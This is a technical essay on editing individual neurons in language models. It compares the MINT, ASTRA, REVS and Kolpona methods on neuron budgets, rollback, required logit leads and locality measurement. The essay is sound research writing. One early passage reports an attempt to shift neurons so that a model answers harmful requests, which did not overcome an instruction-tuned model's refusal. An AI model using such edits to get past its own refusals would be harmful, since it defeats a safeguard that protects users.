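An informal forum post describes about 20 hours of experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 neurons. The experimenter used the same question as Arora and colleagues, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, but tried to make the model answer "Sacramento". This is closer to choosing an answer, since "Sacramento" is not an intermediate step toward "Austin". Before any edits, "Sacramento" ranked 76th, with a probability of 0.07%, more than six logits behind "Austin".

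The method compared activations on the Dallas prompt with those on a matching prompt about San Francisco. It ranked neurons by the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient of the lead, then added the difference to the highest-ranked neurons. In the best-known result, "Sacramento" gained 5.7 logits and reached a probability of 15.4%, but remained 0.43 logits behind "Austin". According to the post's summary, this came from one neuron in layer 19. According to the fuller account, there were changes at several positions in the text, and that neuron supplied 70% to 80% of the predicted effect, so it is uncertain how much a single neuron contributed.

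Changing more neurons moved "Sacramento" above "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs with changes only at the last token. Changing as few as five neurons in the last eight layers could reverse the order, while changes in the first nine layers had almost no effect.

The figure of 100 neurons comes from another experiment, on replies to harmful requests. The aim was to make the model begin with "Well", which marked an answer to the question, instead of "How", which marked a repetition of it. Changing the 100 highest-ranked neurons shifted the lead by 11.06 logits, compared with 0.05 for random neurons, and changing 200 shifted it by 13.44. The post says in one place that 100 neurons are enough for a reversal, but in another it describes the reversal with 200. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the method shifted the lead by five to seven logits, which wasn't enough to overcome a refusal.

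A commenter objected that these findings weren't surprising, because sorting by gradient would also turn up a small set with a large effect in a large network of random neurons. The experimenter replied that the ranking also requires a neuron's activation to differ between the two prompts, and that many neurons with large gradients don't meet this requirement. That makes the selected neurons more relevant to the change of city, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the best few of 239,616 neurons should have a much larger effect than a random few under almost any sensible ranking. A small count shows that an editor has found effective places to intervene, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model normally relies on so few neurons.

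### Facts that survive removal

Removing a fact seems to take more neurons than these reversals suggest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are spread across many neurons but still interpretable.

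A fact can draw on neurons with broader uses. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Other neurons can also support each of these answers. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as passing through several interpretable paths.

Alternative routes to an answer would make removal harder than the addition example implies, because that example assumes each neuron's contribution stays fixed while the experimenter removes others. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that, for most of the facts tested, at least one alternative set of layers was enough to retrieve the fact. These alternatives were longer and lay deeper in the network than the route the model normally used. An editor might therefore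 remove every neuron that made a large contribution in the original run and still leave the answer in place.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites similar evidence for individual neurons from Chen and colleagues, who describe "degenerate knowledge neurons", where several neurons carry the same fact and removing any one leaves the others. In the paper's own experiments, the neuron with the strongest measured effect matched the one picked out by correlation in only one of five models. A poor ranking could therefore increase the number of neurons an editor has to remove.

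Shone and Dunlap's results are compatible with Yavuz's small counts. Yavuz used questions that small models could only just combine, where a plausible wrong answer was already available, and copied in activations that supported that answer. A well-established fact is likely to have a larger lead over other answers and more independent support. But the two studies used different models and interventions, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters.

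*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for ordinary prediction and found a far larger count. The researchers kept the most active neurons on each token, set the others to zero and allowed the average prediction loss to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number they had to keep rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, but fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as a share of all neurons.

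The model needs these thousands of neurons to predict all kinds of text, while an editor wants to change only one prediction. It could need 100,000 neurons to write normally and still give a different answer after someone changes four of them.

### Why rewriting can take only one neuron

Removing a neuron subtracts only what it was adding. If each neuron adds 0.3 logits to the produced token's lead, overcoming a lead of 3 logits requires removing more than ten neurons, unless the removals also change later layers' outputs in a way that shrinks the lead.

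Scaling the activation by a negative factor has a larger effect, but the neuron still can't write in a new direction. A weight edit removes this restriction because the editor can point the write vector toward the target and make it as long as needed.

By the earlier formula for the smallest patch, the length that one neuron needs is

length = γ × s / (|a| × |c|)

where γ is the shortfall in the lead, s the final scale, a the activation and c the target token's output direction minus the produced token's. For any activation other than zero, some length satisfies this equation. One neuron can therefore always supply the required lead over a single rival, if one ignores later layers and changes in the scale. This explains how MINT could repair errors with an average of one neuron even though removing a fact usually takes many.

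It also means that needing to edit only one neuron is weak evidence of where the model got its original answer. In a removal experiment, the number of neurons needed does depend on what each neuron was already contributing.

The drawback is that a single neuron may need a very large change. Suppose the shortfall is 3 logits, the scale is 10, the activation is 2 and the length of c is 1.5. The patch must then have length

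3 × 10 / (2 × 1.5) = 10

If correcting the prediction through one neuron takes a patch of length 10, and the neuron's original write vector has length 1, the change is drastic. Ten equally active neurons could produce the same correction with patches of length 1 each, and a hundred could do it with patches of length 0.1. The total squared change falls from 100 with one neuron to 10 with ten and 1 with a hundred. Editing more neurons therefore changes each one less, but the edit affects text wherever any of them is active.

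Limiting patch length sets a minimum number of neurons that must change. If no patch in the example may be longer than 1, that minimum is 10. Halving the neurons' activations or doubling the shortfall would raise it to 20. The same correction can therefore take one neuron with a procedure that permits large patches but dozens with a stricter one.

The number of tokens matters for a different reason, which is that the corrections can conflict. A write vector has thousands of coordinates, so a single neuron could in principle favor different targets at different positions. But when two corrections conflict, as in the earlier example of the parenthesis and the comma, one neuron may not be enough. If its activation is positive at both positions, any write vector that helps one correction hurts the other, regardless of the vector's length. At least one more neuron has to change, with a different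 pattern of activations across the two positions.

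## Neuron budgets, stopping rules and undoing failed edits

An editor can't know in advance how many neurons a repair will take, or whether it will work, because later layers may respond in ways the formulas don't account for. An editing procedure therefore needs a rule for when to stop. It may also need a limit on how many neurons it can change (the neuron budget) and a way to restore the original weights after a failure (rollback).

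### MINT's loop

MINT has a simple rule. Once it has ranked the neurons, it repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt.
2. If the target ranks first, keep the changes and stop.
3. Otherwise, patch the next neuron on the list and add one to the count.
4. If the count has reached the budget, restore the original weights and give up.

The current version of the method has a budget of five neurons, down from ten in the first version, which Gu and colleagues called MENT. Restoring the weights takes little memory, since the program only has to keep a copy of each write vector it changes, or 4,096 numbers per neuron in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping a copy is safer than subtracting the patch, which can leave the weights slightly different from the originals because of rounding.

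As printed, the algorithm checks the prediction before each patch and the budget after it. With a budget of five, the fifth patch reaches the limit, so the algorithm restores the original weights without checking the new prediction. Even if that patch had put the target first, the algorithm would discard it and record a failure, so only four patches can ever count towards a success. Running the model once more between steps 3 and 4 would fix this. The actual software may already do so, since printed algorithms often simplify the code.

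The missing test probably made very little difference to MINT. Its successful repairs used an average of 1.00 neurons after rounding, so at most about one in 200 used a second neuron. If a second neuron so rarely helps, a fifth would hardly ever help. In the first version, repairs took slightly more neurons, but very few took more than five, and raising the budget above ten had almost no effect.

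The same flaw would matter more in a procedure that typically needs several neurons. When Gu and colleagues ran the knowledge-neuron method with a budget of ten, the number of neurons in its successful edits was spread evenly over the permitted range. If the method had left the tenth change untested, it would have missed about a tenth of its successes.

### Repairs on three coding datasets

Gu and colleagues compared the first version of MINT with knowledge neurons on a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. In the FIMAX dataset, the model has to list the Python library functions needed for a task. In CoNaLa, it writes a line of Python from a description, and in SPoC it translates pseudocode into C++. The table gives the percentage of answers in which every token was correct:

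| Dataset | No edit | Knowledge neurons | MINT, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIMAX | 47.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| CoNaLa | 5.2 | 6.4 | 66.9 |
| SPoC | 34.2 | 37.4 | 92.5 |

They tested each repair on the same example they had used to make it. The results therefore show how often a repair works on that example, not whether it carries over to other prompts.

Gu and colleagues blame the knowledge-neuron method's update, which only doubles activations, more than its search for neurons. This fits their finding that allowing around 100 neurons per error improved the results only slightly. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the method, because its search needs other prompts with the same correct next token, which are harder to find for code than for facts about capitals.

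MINT scored lower on CoNaLa because a single unrepaired token makes the whole line wrong, and the average answer had almost six wrong tokens to repair. MINT repaired 88.7% of them. If the failures had been spread at random, only about half of the lines would have come out right. In fact 66.9% did, which suggests that failures tended to fall in the same lines.

### The cost of failed repairs

An average of 1.00 neuron per solved failure covers only the repairs that worked, so it doesn't measure how easy failures are to repair in general. A method that fixed 1% of errors with one neuron each would have the same average as one that fixed 99% that way.

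For the first version, Gu and colleagues also published how often each method gave up, which makes it possible to include the failures. The last column below adds up all the neurons changed, counting ten for every failed attempt, and divides by the number of solved errors:

| Dataset and method | Errors given up | Neurons per solved error | Same, including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIMAX, MINT | 9.3% | 1.24 | 2.3 |
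| FIMAX, knowledge neurons | 79.2% | 5.46 | 44 |
| CoNaLa, MINT | 11.3% | 1.47 | 2.7 |
| CoNaLa, knowledge neurons | 88.0% | 4.64 | 78 |
| SPoC, MINT | 4.6% | 1.26 | 1.7 |
| SPoC, knowledge neurons | 91.2% | 4.53 | 108 |

When only solved errors are counted, the knowledge neurons method needed about four times as many neurons as MINT. When failures are also counted, the ratio rises to between about 19 and 62. Gu and colleagues made a similar correction by counting each failure as 11 neurons and averaging over all errors.

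The right average depends on its purpose. Rolled-back changes don't remain in the weights, so the average over successes correctly describes how many neurons a kept repair changes. It doesn't measure the chance of success or the computing time spent on failures.

Rolling back failed edits can also make a method look harmless. On a separate benchmark of 450 code examples, Gu and colleagues measured how far each method moved the target token in the rankings for unrelated prompts. MINT moved it by an average of 5.9 places. The knowledge-neuron method moved it by zero because it had failed on every example and rolled back its edits, so the measurement compared the original model with itself.

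Patching random neurons had a similar result. It moved the target by only 0.06 places, but it nearly always failed within the budget of ten neurons. The first version added a vector of fixed size, whereas patching random neurons did fix the original error with the later version's adjustable patches. So how often the editor gives up depends on how the patch is calculated as well as on which neurons it chooses.

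### Keeping partial results

Other methods use different stopping rules, and some keep their edits even when those edits miss the target. REVS, which Ashuach and colleagues designed to suppress memorized email addresses and similar secrets, edits neurons one at a time within a layer. After each edit, it converts the layer's output into a ranking of the vocabulary and checks the unwanted token's rank. It moves on to the next layer once it has edited the maximum number of neurons or the token has fallen far enough.

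For email addresses in Llama 3 8B, the target rank was about 750th out of 128,256 tokens, and the limit was 45 neurons per layer. For social security numbers, which the team had trained the model to memorize, the limit was 130. In GPT-J, the target rank was about 2,600th out of 50,400, with at most 30 neurons per layer. These limits apply separately to each layer and each unwanted token, so the total number of edited neurons can be much larger.

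Unlike MINT, REVS checks the ranking after its last edit, but it has no rollback, so a token that reaches only 400th place in a layer stays there. Keeping a partial edit makes sense when demoting a token, because moving a secret from 1st to 400th place makes it much harder to extract, even if the goal was 750th. It is less useful when promoting one, since moving a target from 400th to 2nd place doesn't change the output under greedy decoding.

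The drawback is that an edit can fall short of its goal and still do damage elsewhere. Reaching the goal inside each layer also doesn't guarantee the final result, because attention and other layers add to the same logits. Ashuach and colleagues scored each address by the final rank of whichever of its two edited tokens ranked lower, with full marks if that token was 100th or further down. Llama's addresses averaged only 59.7 out of 100, although the goal inside the layers was 750th place. Some of the shortfall may come from interference between edits, since the team edited out 50 addresses before measuring any.

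ASTRA also keeps whatever it has changed. It sets aside 16 neurons for each token in the reference answer and divides them evenly among the layers it has selected. Each selected layer gets at least 16 neurons, but never more than 4% of its neurons. Suppose a model has eight selected layers with 14,336 neurons each:

| Length of answer | Neurons per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 16 (minimum) | 128 |
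| 100 tokens | 200 | 1,600 |
| 400 tokens | 573 (maximum) | 4,584 |

In MINT, the budget is an upper limit, and an easy repair uses only one neuron. In ASTRA, it is an allotment that depends on the length of the answer, regardless of how hard the repair is. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it was 0.22% to 0.52% of all MLP neurons in the two larger models and 0.76% to 0.95% in the smallest.

It isn't clear how many of these neurons ASTRA needs. Gu and colleagues lost 4.4 percentage points when they used eight per answer token, but they also cut the number of prompt wordings from four to two. With one wording and the full number of neurons, they lost 6.5 points, so using fewer neurons may explain only part of the 4.4-point loss.

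ASTRA adjusts the same neurons for at most ten rounds, and each round ends with a patch. If it reaches that limit, it doesn't test the last patch, so it can keep one that failed. MINT's printed algorithm also skips this test at its limit, but the risk there is discarding a patch that worked.

A final check would take only one more run of the model for each wording of the prompt. Gu and colleagues recommend testing for unwanted changes before accepting a patch. They also suggest storing each patch as a small file of differences, so that someone can review and reverse it later.

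### Keeping only edits that help

MINT accepts an edit if the target ranks first on the prompt being repaired. A stricter rule accepts an edit only if the model gets better at its task. *Kolpona* (Farazi, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

They looked for mistakes that a model made repeatedly on practice tasks, such as declaring the same port of a circuit twice, rather than repairing single errors. For each repeated mistake, they rewrote one neuron, or occasionally two. They replaced the input vectors as well as the write vector, so that the neuron would become active only where the mistake usually begins. The edit for duplicate ports acts after the word `output` in a list of ports. It raises the logit of `reg` by 4 and lowers that of `logic` by 4, and it reduced duplicate declarations from 27 to 3.

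To decide whether to keep an edit, Farazi and colleagues ran the edited and unedited models on the same 128 to 512 practice tasks, with the same random seeds. They had not used any of these tasks to design the edit. They counted a gain when only the edited model solved a task and a loss when only the unedited model did. They kept the edit if it removed the targeted mistake, caused no new type of failure, and had more gains than losses.

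Such a test catches harm that MINT's rule would miss. Changing one token also changes everything the model writes after it, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one by chance. Farazi and colleagues express the overall effect as

change in success rate = share of outputs changed × (share of those rescued − share of those broken)

If an edit changes 10% of the outputs, and turns 30% of those from failures into successes and 10% from successes into failures, the success rate rises by only 2 percentage points. Even correcting a rare mistake every time can't raise the success rate by more than the share of outputs that the correction changes.

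Having more gains than losses is weak evidence on its own that an edit helps. Suppose a useless edit changes the outcome on ten tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. It will have more gains than losses about 38% of the time, so if someone tried 20 such edits, about seven or eight would pass. Requiring at least nine gains out of ten would reduce the pass rate to about 1%.

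For this reason, Farazi and colleagues also tested groups of accepted edits on the whole practice pool with an exact McNemar test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce so many more gains than losses. The third round of edits raised the success rate by 1.3 percentage points on 10,824 tasks (p = 0.008). A larger comparison also confirmed the fourth round, which gained 1.5 points.

After all four rounds, editing 16 neurons had raised the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on a standard Verilog benchmark from 31.7% to 55.4%. The model did better on 63 tasks and worse on 9. The benchmark wasn't completely independent, because an early evaluation on it revealed a mistake that the second round corrected. But this seems likely to explain only a small part of the improvement, and success also doubled on another benchmark, from 19% to 38%.

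The published account mentions one discarded edit, whose neuron was slightly active at every position and so affected all predictions through the final normalization. After that, the team counted how often each new neuron fired on several hundred thousand ordinary positions before running the slower comparison. They don't report how many edits they rejected, so readers can't tell how many attempts the successful ones took.

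They also made at least one exception to their rule, which requires an edit to gain more tasks than it loses. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, they kept an edit that makes the model more likely to begin by using a software tool. On 200 practice tasks, the edit raised the number of answers that opened with the intended tool call from 181 to 198, but it gained seven tasks and lost seven.

The team added 128 spare neurons with zero weights to each MLP layer of this larger model and wrote edits only into those, so removing an edit restores the original model exactly, with no old weights to recover. In the smaller model, they overwrote existing neurons that were rarely active. An edit there could fail either because the new neuron caused harm or because the old one had been useful.

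The main limitation of this approach is that it needs many tasks that a computer can grade. It also takes hundreds of complete answers to judge one edit, while MINT needs only one prediction. The extra work is probably worthwhile when the edit changes a habit that affects many answers. If the edit corrects a single outdated fact, there may be no suitable set of tasks, and the effect on average performance would be too small to detect.

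### How large a lead to require

MINT stops as soon as the target ranks first, so it requires effectively no lead. In an illustration by Gu and colleagues that uses the alphabet as the vocabulary, the target finishes with a probability of 32.6% and the runner-up with 18.2%, a lead of only 0.58 logits. This would be a success under MINT's rule but a failure under ASTRA's, which requires a lead of five logits.

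A small lead may not survive when the repaired model writes its own answer to a differently worded prompt. To test how much the required lead matters, Gu and colleagues lowered it from five logits to one and left the rest of ASTRA unchanged. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all their tests:

| Model and language | No repair | Required lead of 1 | Required lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
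| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.2 | 8.2 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 5.1 | 23.7 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 13.5 | 32.2 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 34.7 | 56.4 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 15.4 | 27.9 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 28.4 | 53.8 | 80.5 |

Across all tasks, the smaller lead lowered the pass rate by 31.4 percentage points. For MiniCPM5-1B on Python, it removed almost all of the repair's benefit.

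Programs are especially sensitive to small leads because many tokens have to be right, so even a modest risk per token can ruin most programs. Suppose an answer contains 20 repaired tokens, and the new prompt shifts each lead independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 logits. A lead of 1 then has a 31% chance of reversing, and the chance that all 20 tokens survive is less than one in a thousand. With a lead of 5, each token has a 0.6% chance of reversing, and all 20 survive 88% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real leads vary and don't shift independently.

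A larger required lead also means larger changes to the weights. By the earlier formula, the smallest patch grows in proportion to the shortfall:

| Target's current lead | Shortfall if 1 is required | Shortfall if 5 is required |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| +2 | none | 3 |

The higher requirement doubles the length of the patch when the target is well behind, and more than quadruples it when the target is only just behind. It also requires corrections for tokens that already rank first, and these can conflict with the other corrections.

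Requiring a larger lead soon becomes impractical with few neurons. In the earlier example, a shortfall of 3 logits required a patch of length 10 in a neuron whose write vector had length 1. Raising the required lead by five logits would increase the patch length to about 27. If no patch could be longer than 1, the editor would need at least 27 equally active neurons instead of 10. ASTRA can require a lead of five because it spreads the edit over many neurons, whose write vectors each typically change by less than a quarter of their length.

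For long programs, a lead of five clearly worked better than a lead of one. The ablation compared only those two values and measured only how many programs passed, so it doesn't show that five is best. A lead of three might keep most of the benefit with smaller patches and fewer side effects. For a single token on a fixed prompt, a small lead may be enough, because no other prediction has to stay correct.

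It is hard to judge where MINT falls between these cases. It sets each patch's strength to maximize the target's probability, so many of its repairs may leave the target with a lead well above zero. But its stopping rule doesn't guarantee this, and a count of repaired errors doesn't distinguish a lead of 0.01 from a lead of 10.

### Reporting an editing run

A useful report gives the number of attempted edits, including those the researchers rejected by hand, the number that met the stopping rule, and the number that were rolled back. If a method keeps partial repairs, as ASTRA does, these need a separate count. The published ASTRA results include the pass rate of the finished programs but not the number of repairs that still had failing tokens after the tenth round.

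When an edit fails, papers should also report how far the target trailed the top prediction before the edit and after the last patch. This would distinguish attempts that ran out of neurons just short of the goal, where a larger budget would help, from attempts that made no progress, like the four cases in which none of Yavuz's subsets could reverse the answer.

A report should give the size of the edits that stay in the model as well as the number of neurons edited, since one large patch or many small ones can make the same correction. Gu and colleagues report the size of ASTRA's patches as a share of the original write vector's length, which makes patches easier to compare across neurons and models.

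The last figure is the target's lead over its strongest rival. For an answer with many tokens, the smallest lead is more informative than the average, because one wrong token can break a program. If a model receives several edits in a row, researchers should measure these leads again after the last edit. Otherwise, they may count as successes some repairs that a later edit has undone.

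## How an edit reaches other predictions, and how that is measured

A weight edit can undo an earlier repair or change predictions the editor never checked, because the patch stays in the neuron's write vector and the neuron adds it to the residual stream on every text where it is active.

### The same patch on another prompt

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context changes only the vector's strength. MINT, STAR and ASTRA change the vector but not the neuron's input weights, so the editor can choose what the neuron writes but not where it fires.

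On another prompt, let a′ be the neuron's activation and s′ the final scale. By the direct path, a patch δ then moves the logit of every token v, with output direction u_v, by

change in logit of v = a′ × (δ · u_v) / s′

The dot products are the same on every prompt, so the edit pushes the same tokens up and down in the same proportions each time. Only the strength varies, except that a negative activation reverses all the changes.

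In the earlier three-token example, two rounds of editing gave a neuron with an activation of 2 a total patch of (−0.355, 0.24). Suppose the same neuron fires at 0.5 on another prompt, with the scale still at 1. The table shows the changes, along with the logits on one such prompt:

| Token | Change | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.355 | 3.0 | 2.645 |
| T | +0.24 | 2.0 | 2.24 |
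| U | +0.05 | 2.8 | 2.85 |

When the neuron fires at 0.5, T gains 0.595 on P, so T now outranks P wherever P led it by less than 0.595. On the prompt in the table, P led T by 1, so T stays behind. But U gains 0.405 on P, which led it by only 0.2, so U now ranks first. The edit has moved P out of first place without putting T there, and a test that only checks whether T now ranks first on other prompts would miss this.

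When an edit changes several neurons, their effects add up. If each neuron's patch is proportional to its activation a_j on the repaired prompt, as in STAR's calculated patch, and the scales are equal, another prompt receives this fraction of the intended shift:

fraction = (sum of a_j × a′_j) / (sum of a_j²)

Suppose two neurons both fire at 2 on the repaired prompt, but at 0.5 and 2 on another prompt. The other prompt then receives (1 + 4) / 8, or 62.5%, of the shift. This fraction should be close to 1 on a rephrasing of the repaired prompt (generalization) and close to 0 on an unrelated prompt (locality). If the edited neurons fire identically on two prompts, the direct effect on both is the same whatever the editor writes into them, so the editor can separate the two prompts only by choosing different neurons.

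Like the direct-contribution formula, this formula leaves out changes in the scale and the responses of later layers. It also leaves out the edit's effect through earlier positions in the text. The neuron adds its patch wherever it is active, and attention in later layers can carry that change to the position where the model predicts. An edit to the last layer can't spread this way within a prompt, because no attention follows it.

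### Two protections and their limits

The formula has two factors an editor can influence, the activation on other text and the dot products with other tokens.

To keep the activation small, ASTRA relies mostly on neurons that usually have low activations. In the two-neuron example, suppose the neurons' typical activations on unrelated text are 0.5 and 2. ASTRA's protective weights are then 4 and 0.25, and the fraction of the edit that reaches the other prompt falls from 62.5% to 5/17, or about 29%.

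Many other editors put the same protection into the quantity they minimize. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write this quantity as

squared error on the edits + λ × squared change in the layer's output on other text

where λ sets the strength of the protection. For a single edit, if one ignores correlations between neurons, the best patch for each neuron is proportional to its activation divided by its average squared activation on the other text. That is ASTRA's weighting. MEMIT, which uses the full version, also takes into account which neurons fire together.

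Either way, the protection is limited by how well the sample represents other text. A neuron for a rare topic would show little activity on all 32 of ASTRA's unrelated prompts, even if it fires strongly whenever that topic comes up.

ASTRA keeps the dot products small by writing the direction that disturbs the logits least overall for a given gain in the lead. This protects bystanders such as U, but not the produced token. Wherever the neuron fires with the same sign as on the repaired prompt, the target still gains on the produced token by the full amount. In the `wait_for` example, the closing parenthesis would gain on the comma in every other function call that activates the edited neurons, including calls where the comma is correct.

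### Whether a neuron has one job

An edit is easier to keep from affecting other predictions if each neuron responds to only one kind of text. Three publications from autumn 2026 argue that researchers were mostly wrong in their long-held assumption that most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how weak an activation the audits include. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

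If this is right, most side effects of an edit should be on text related to the neuron's function, and the prompts closest to the edited one would be most at risk. A patch to a "Lion King" neuron would not change the model's answers about chemistry, but it could worsen answers to other questions about the film.

Tigges and colleagues studied how a neuron's influence depends on how strongly it activates. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of MLP neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

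If weak firings of the whole write vector hardly matter on average, weak firings of a short patch, such as one a tenth as long, should matter even less. This argument is less reassuring for a method that puts the whole correction into one neuron, because that patch can be longer than the original write vector.

An edit's reach also depends on how many neurons it changes. Editing one neuron that is in its influential range on 6% of positions barely affects the other 94%. If ten such neurons fired independently, at least one would be in that range on 46% of positions, and with a hundred, on 99.8%. Neurons selected for the same prompt tend to fire together, so the real percentages should be lower, but an edit to a thousand neurons probably affects most text at least slightly.

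Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output, as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One of their neurons adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer. It counts as contributing one concept because it adds the same word both times, but a patch that corrects one of those facts would still affect the other. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an editor who relied on it wouldn't expect this side effect.

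Even a neuron with one clean output gains a second when it is edited. ASTRA's patches are almost perpendicular to the write vectors they change, so the new output is largely unrelated to the old one. The editor needs to know where the neuron fires, and evidence about its output shows this only indirectly.

In a November reply, inneratom-ai questioned how far the sparsity result extends. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. Under their rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included, and 7.8% when only the chosen experts are counted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the part that decides which expert handles a token. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The inneratom-ai researchers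 haven't yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used or tested the 90% figure.

As models grow, they need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their neurons. inneratom-ai found this pattern in Gemma 3 and in three other families of dense models (models without experts), though the number needed per token rose only 1.4-fold in Granite. The share is more relevant to side effects because it equals the chance that a randomly chosen edited neuron matters on a given token. That chance is 38% in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and a share of 21% would make it little more than half as large. Editing a fixed number of neurons should therefore disturb other predictions less in a larger model. But edited neurons aren't a random sample, and a method that edits more neurons in wider layers would lose some of this advantage.

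A few neurons are also risky to edit because they contain "super weights", single weights whose removal breaks a model. In OLMo-1B, zeroing one number in the output matrix of an early MLP layer raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17 to almost 2,900, and the model repeats "the ocean". That number is one coordinate of one neuron's write vector. Adding a small patch to such a neuron leaves most of the weight in place, but MINT's patch also shrinks the old write vector, which could do serious damage. The harm from editing a typical neuron therefore doesn't show how much harm editing the worst one could do.

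### Accuracy on prompts that should not change

Researchers usually test locality by asking the edited model questions whose answers should not have changed. CounterFact uses questions about close neighbors of the edited fact. For example, if the edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, a neighboring prompt might be about the native language of Montesquieu, which should still be French. The neighborhood score is the share of such prompts on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. Other tests require every token of the right answer to rank first.

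To check what these tests measure, Liu and colleagues took 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and had another model judge whether the answers of an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the dataset's. Only about 33% did. Even on those questions, the dataset's exact wording ranked first only 0.5% of the time, because the model phrased its answers differently. On the questions where the model and the dataset disagreed, the model still predicted 37.6% of the dataset's answer tokens correctly when the test supplied the earlier tokens. For example, after "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person in the question.

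They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT on CounterFact facts and varied λ. A weaker protection allows larger changes on other text, so a useful measure of locality should get worse:

| | Right answer ranks first | Right answer beats the new one | Top-ranked token unchanged | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| λ 100 times the usual | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
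| Usual λ | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| λ a hundredth of the usual | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the usual setting, the edits changed the top-ranked token on almost a quarter of the prompts. The same edits raised one accuracy measure by two points and lowered the other by less than two. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could honestly conclude that the edits had almost no side effects.

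Rankings of editing methods by accuracy also differed between datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on two datasets using each measure, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement was 0.28 and −0.09 for the two kinds of accuracy, 0.75 for KL divergence and 0.97 for unchanged top-ranked tokens.

One recommended way to measure an edit's effect on other predictions is to compare the edited model with the original instead of with an answer key. The preferred measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that the two models have in common. If the original's top five are A, B, C, D and E, and the edited model's are B, A, C, F and G, the overlap is 60%. The measure ignores order, so the top-five overlap can be 100% even when the top-ranked token has changed. With k = 1, the average overlap is the share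 of questions for which the top-ranked token is unchanged. The measure covers only the first token after the question, so it can miss errors later in the answer.

### The target's gap to first place

For MINT, Gu and colleagues built a benchmark in which each item specifies a target token rather than a correct answer. It has 15 groups of code-completion prompts, covering operators, keywords and function names. Each group pairs one token that the model produces with three alternative targets, and each pair has ten handwritten prompts, for a total of 450 items. For example, one group pairs the produced token `>=` with the targets `<=`, `==` and `!=`.

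Each item serves once as the prompt to repair. The researchers then test the repaired model on the nine other prompts with the same pair of tokens, where the target should now win, and on 14 prompts from the other groups, where it shouldn't. On each prompt they calculate

gap = probability of the top-ranked token − probability of the target

and record how much the repair changed it. They report the average size of the change and its root mean square, which gives large changes more weight. If one of the 14 unrelated gaps moves by 0.56 and the rest stay put, the average is 0.04 and the root mean square 0.15. If all 14 move by 0.04, both are 0.04. Comparing the two figures therefore shows whether the damage is concentrated. A third figure records how much more often the target ranks first.

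The gap shows changes to a repair's own target, even those too small to alter the ranking, but it doesn't always show harm to other tokens. In the three-token example at the start of this section, U replaces P as the top-ranked token while the gap for T only narrows from 0.29 to 0.19. The third figure doesn't change because the target never ranks first.

A larger problem is that none of the prompts tests whether the model still writes `>=` where `>=` is correct. The related prompts all call for replacing the old token, and the unrelated ones come from groups where the model produced a different token. An edit that turned every `>=` into `<=` could therefore get a perfect score on both sets. According to the off-target formula, the missing prompts are most at risk, because they probably activate similar neurons and depend on the same two tokens. In one closer check, done by hand, Gu and colleagues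 repaired a call for the Manhattan distance and confirmed that the model still wrote the right call for the Chebyshev distance.

An edit that does nothing gets a perfect locality score, as the knowledge-neuron method did. Gu and colleagues therefore divide the gain on related prompts by the change on unrelated ones, and leave out methods that changed almost nothing. The ratio can still favor weak edits. In StarCoder2-3B, MINT's ratio for accuracy was 8.2. The version without simulated patches scored 9.4, although it raised accuracy on related prompts less than half as much. Reporting the gain and the change separately, or comparing methods at the same success rate, is more informative.

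### How far the whole distribution moves

KL divergence takes every token into account. With P for the original model's probabilities and P* for the edited model's, it is

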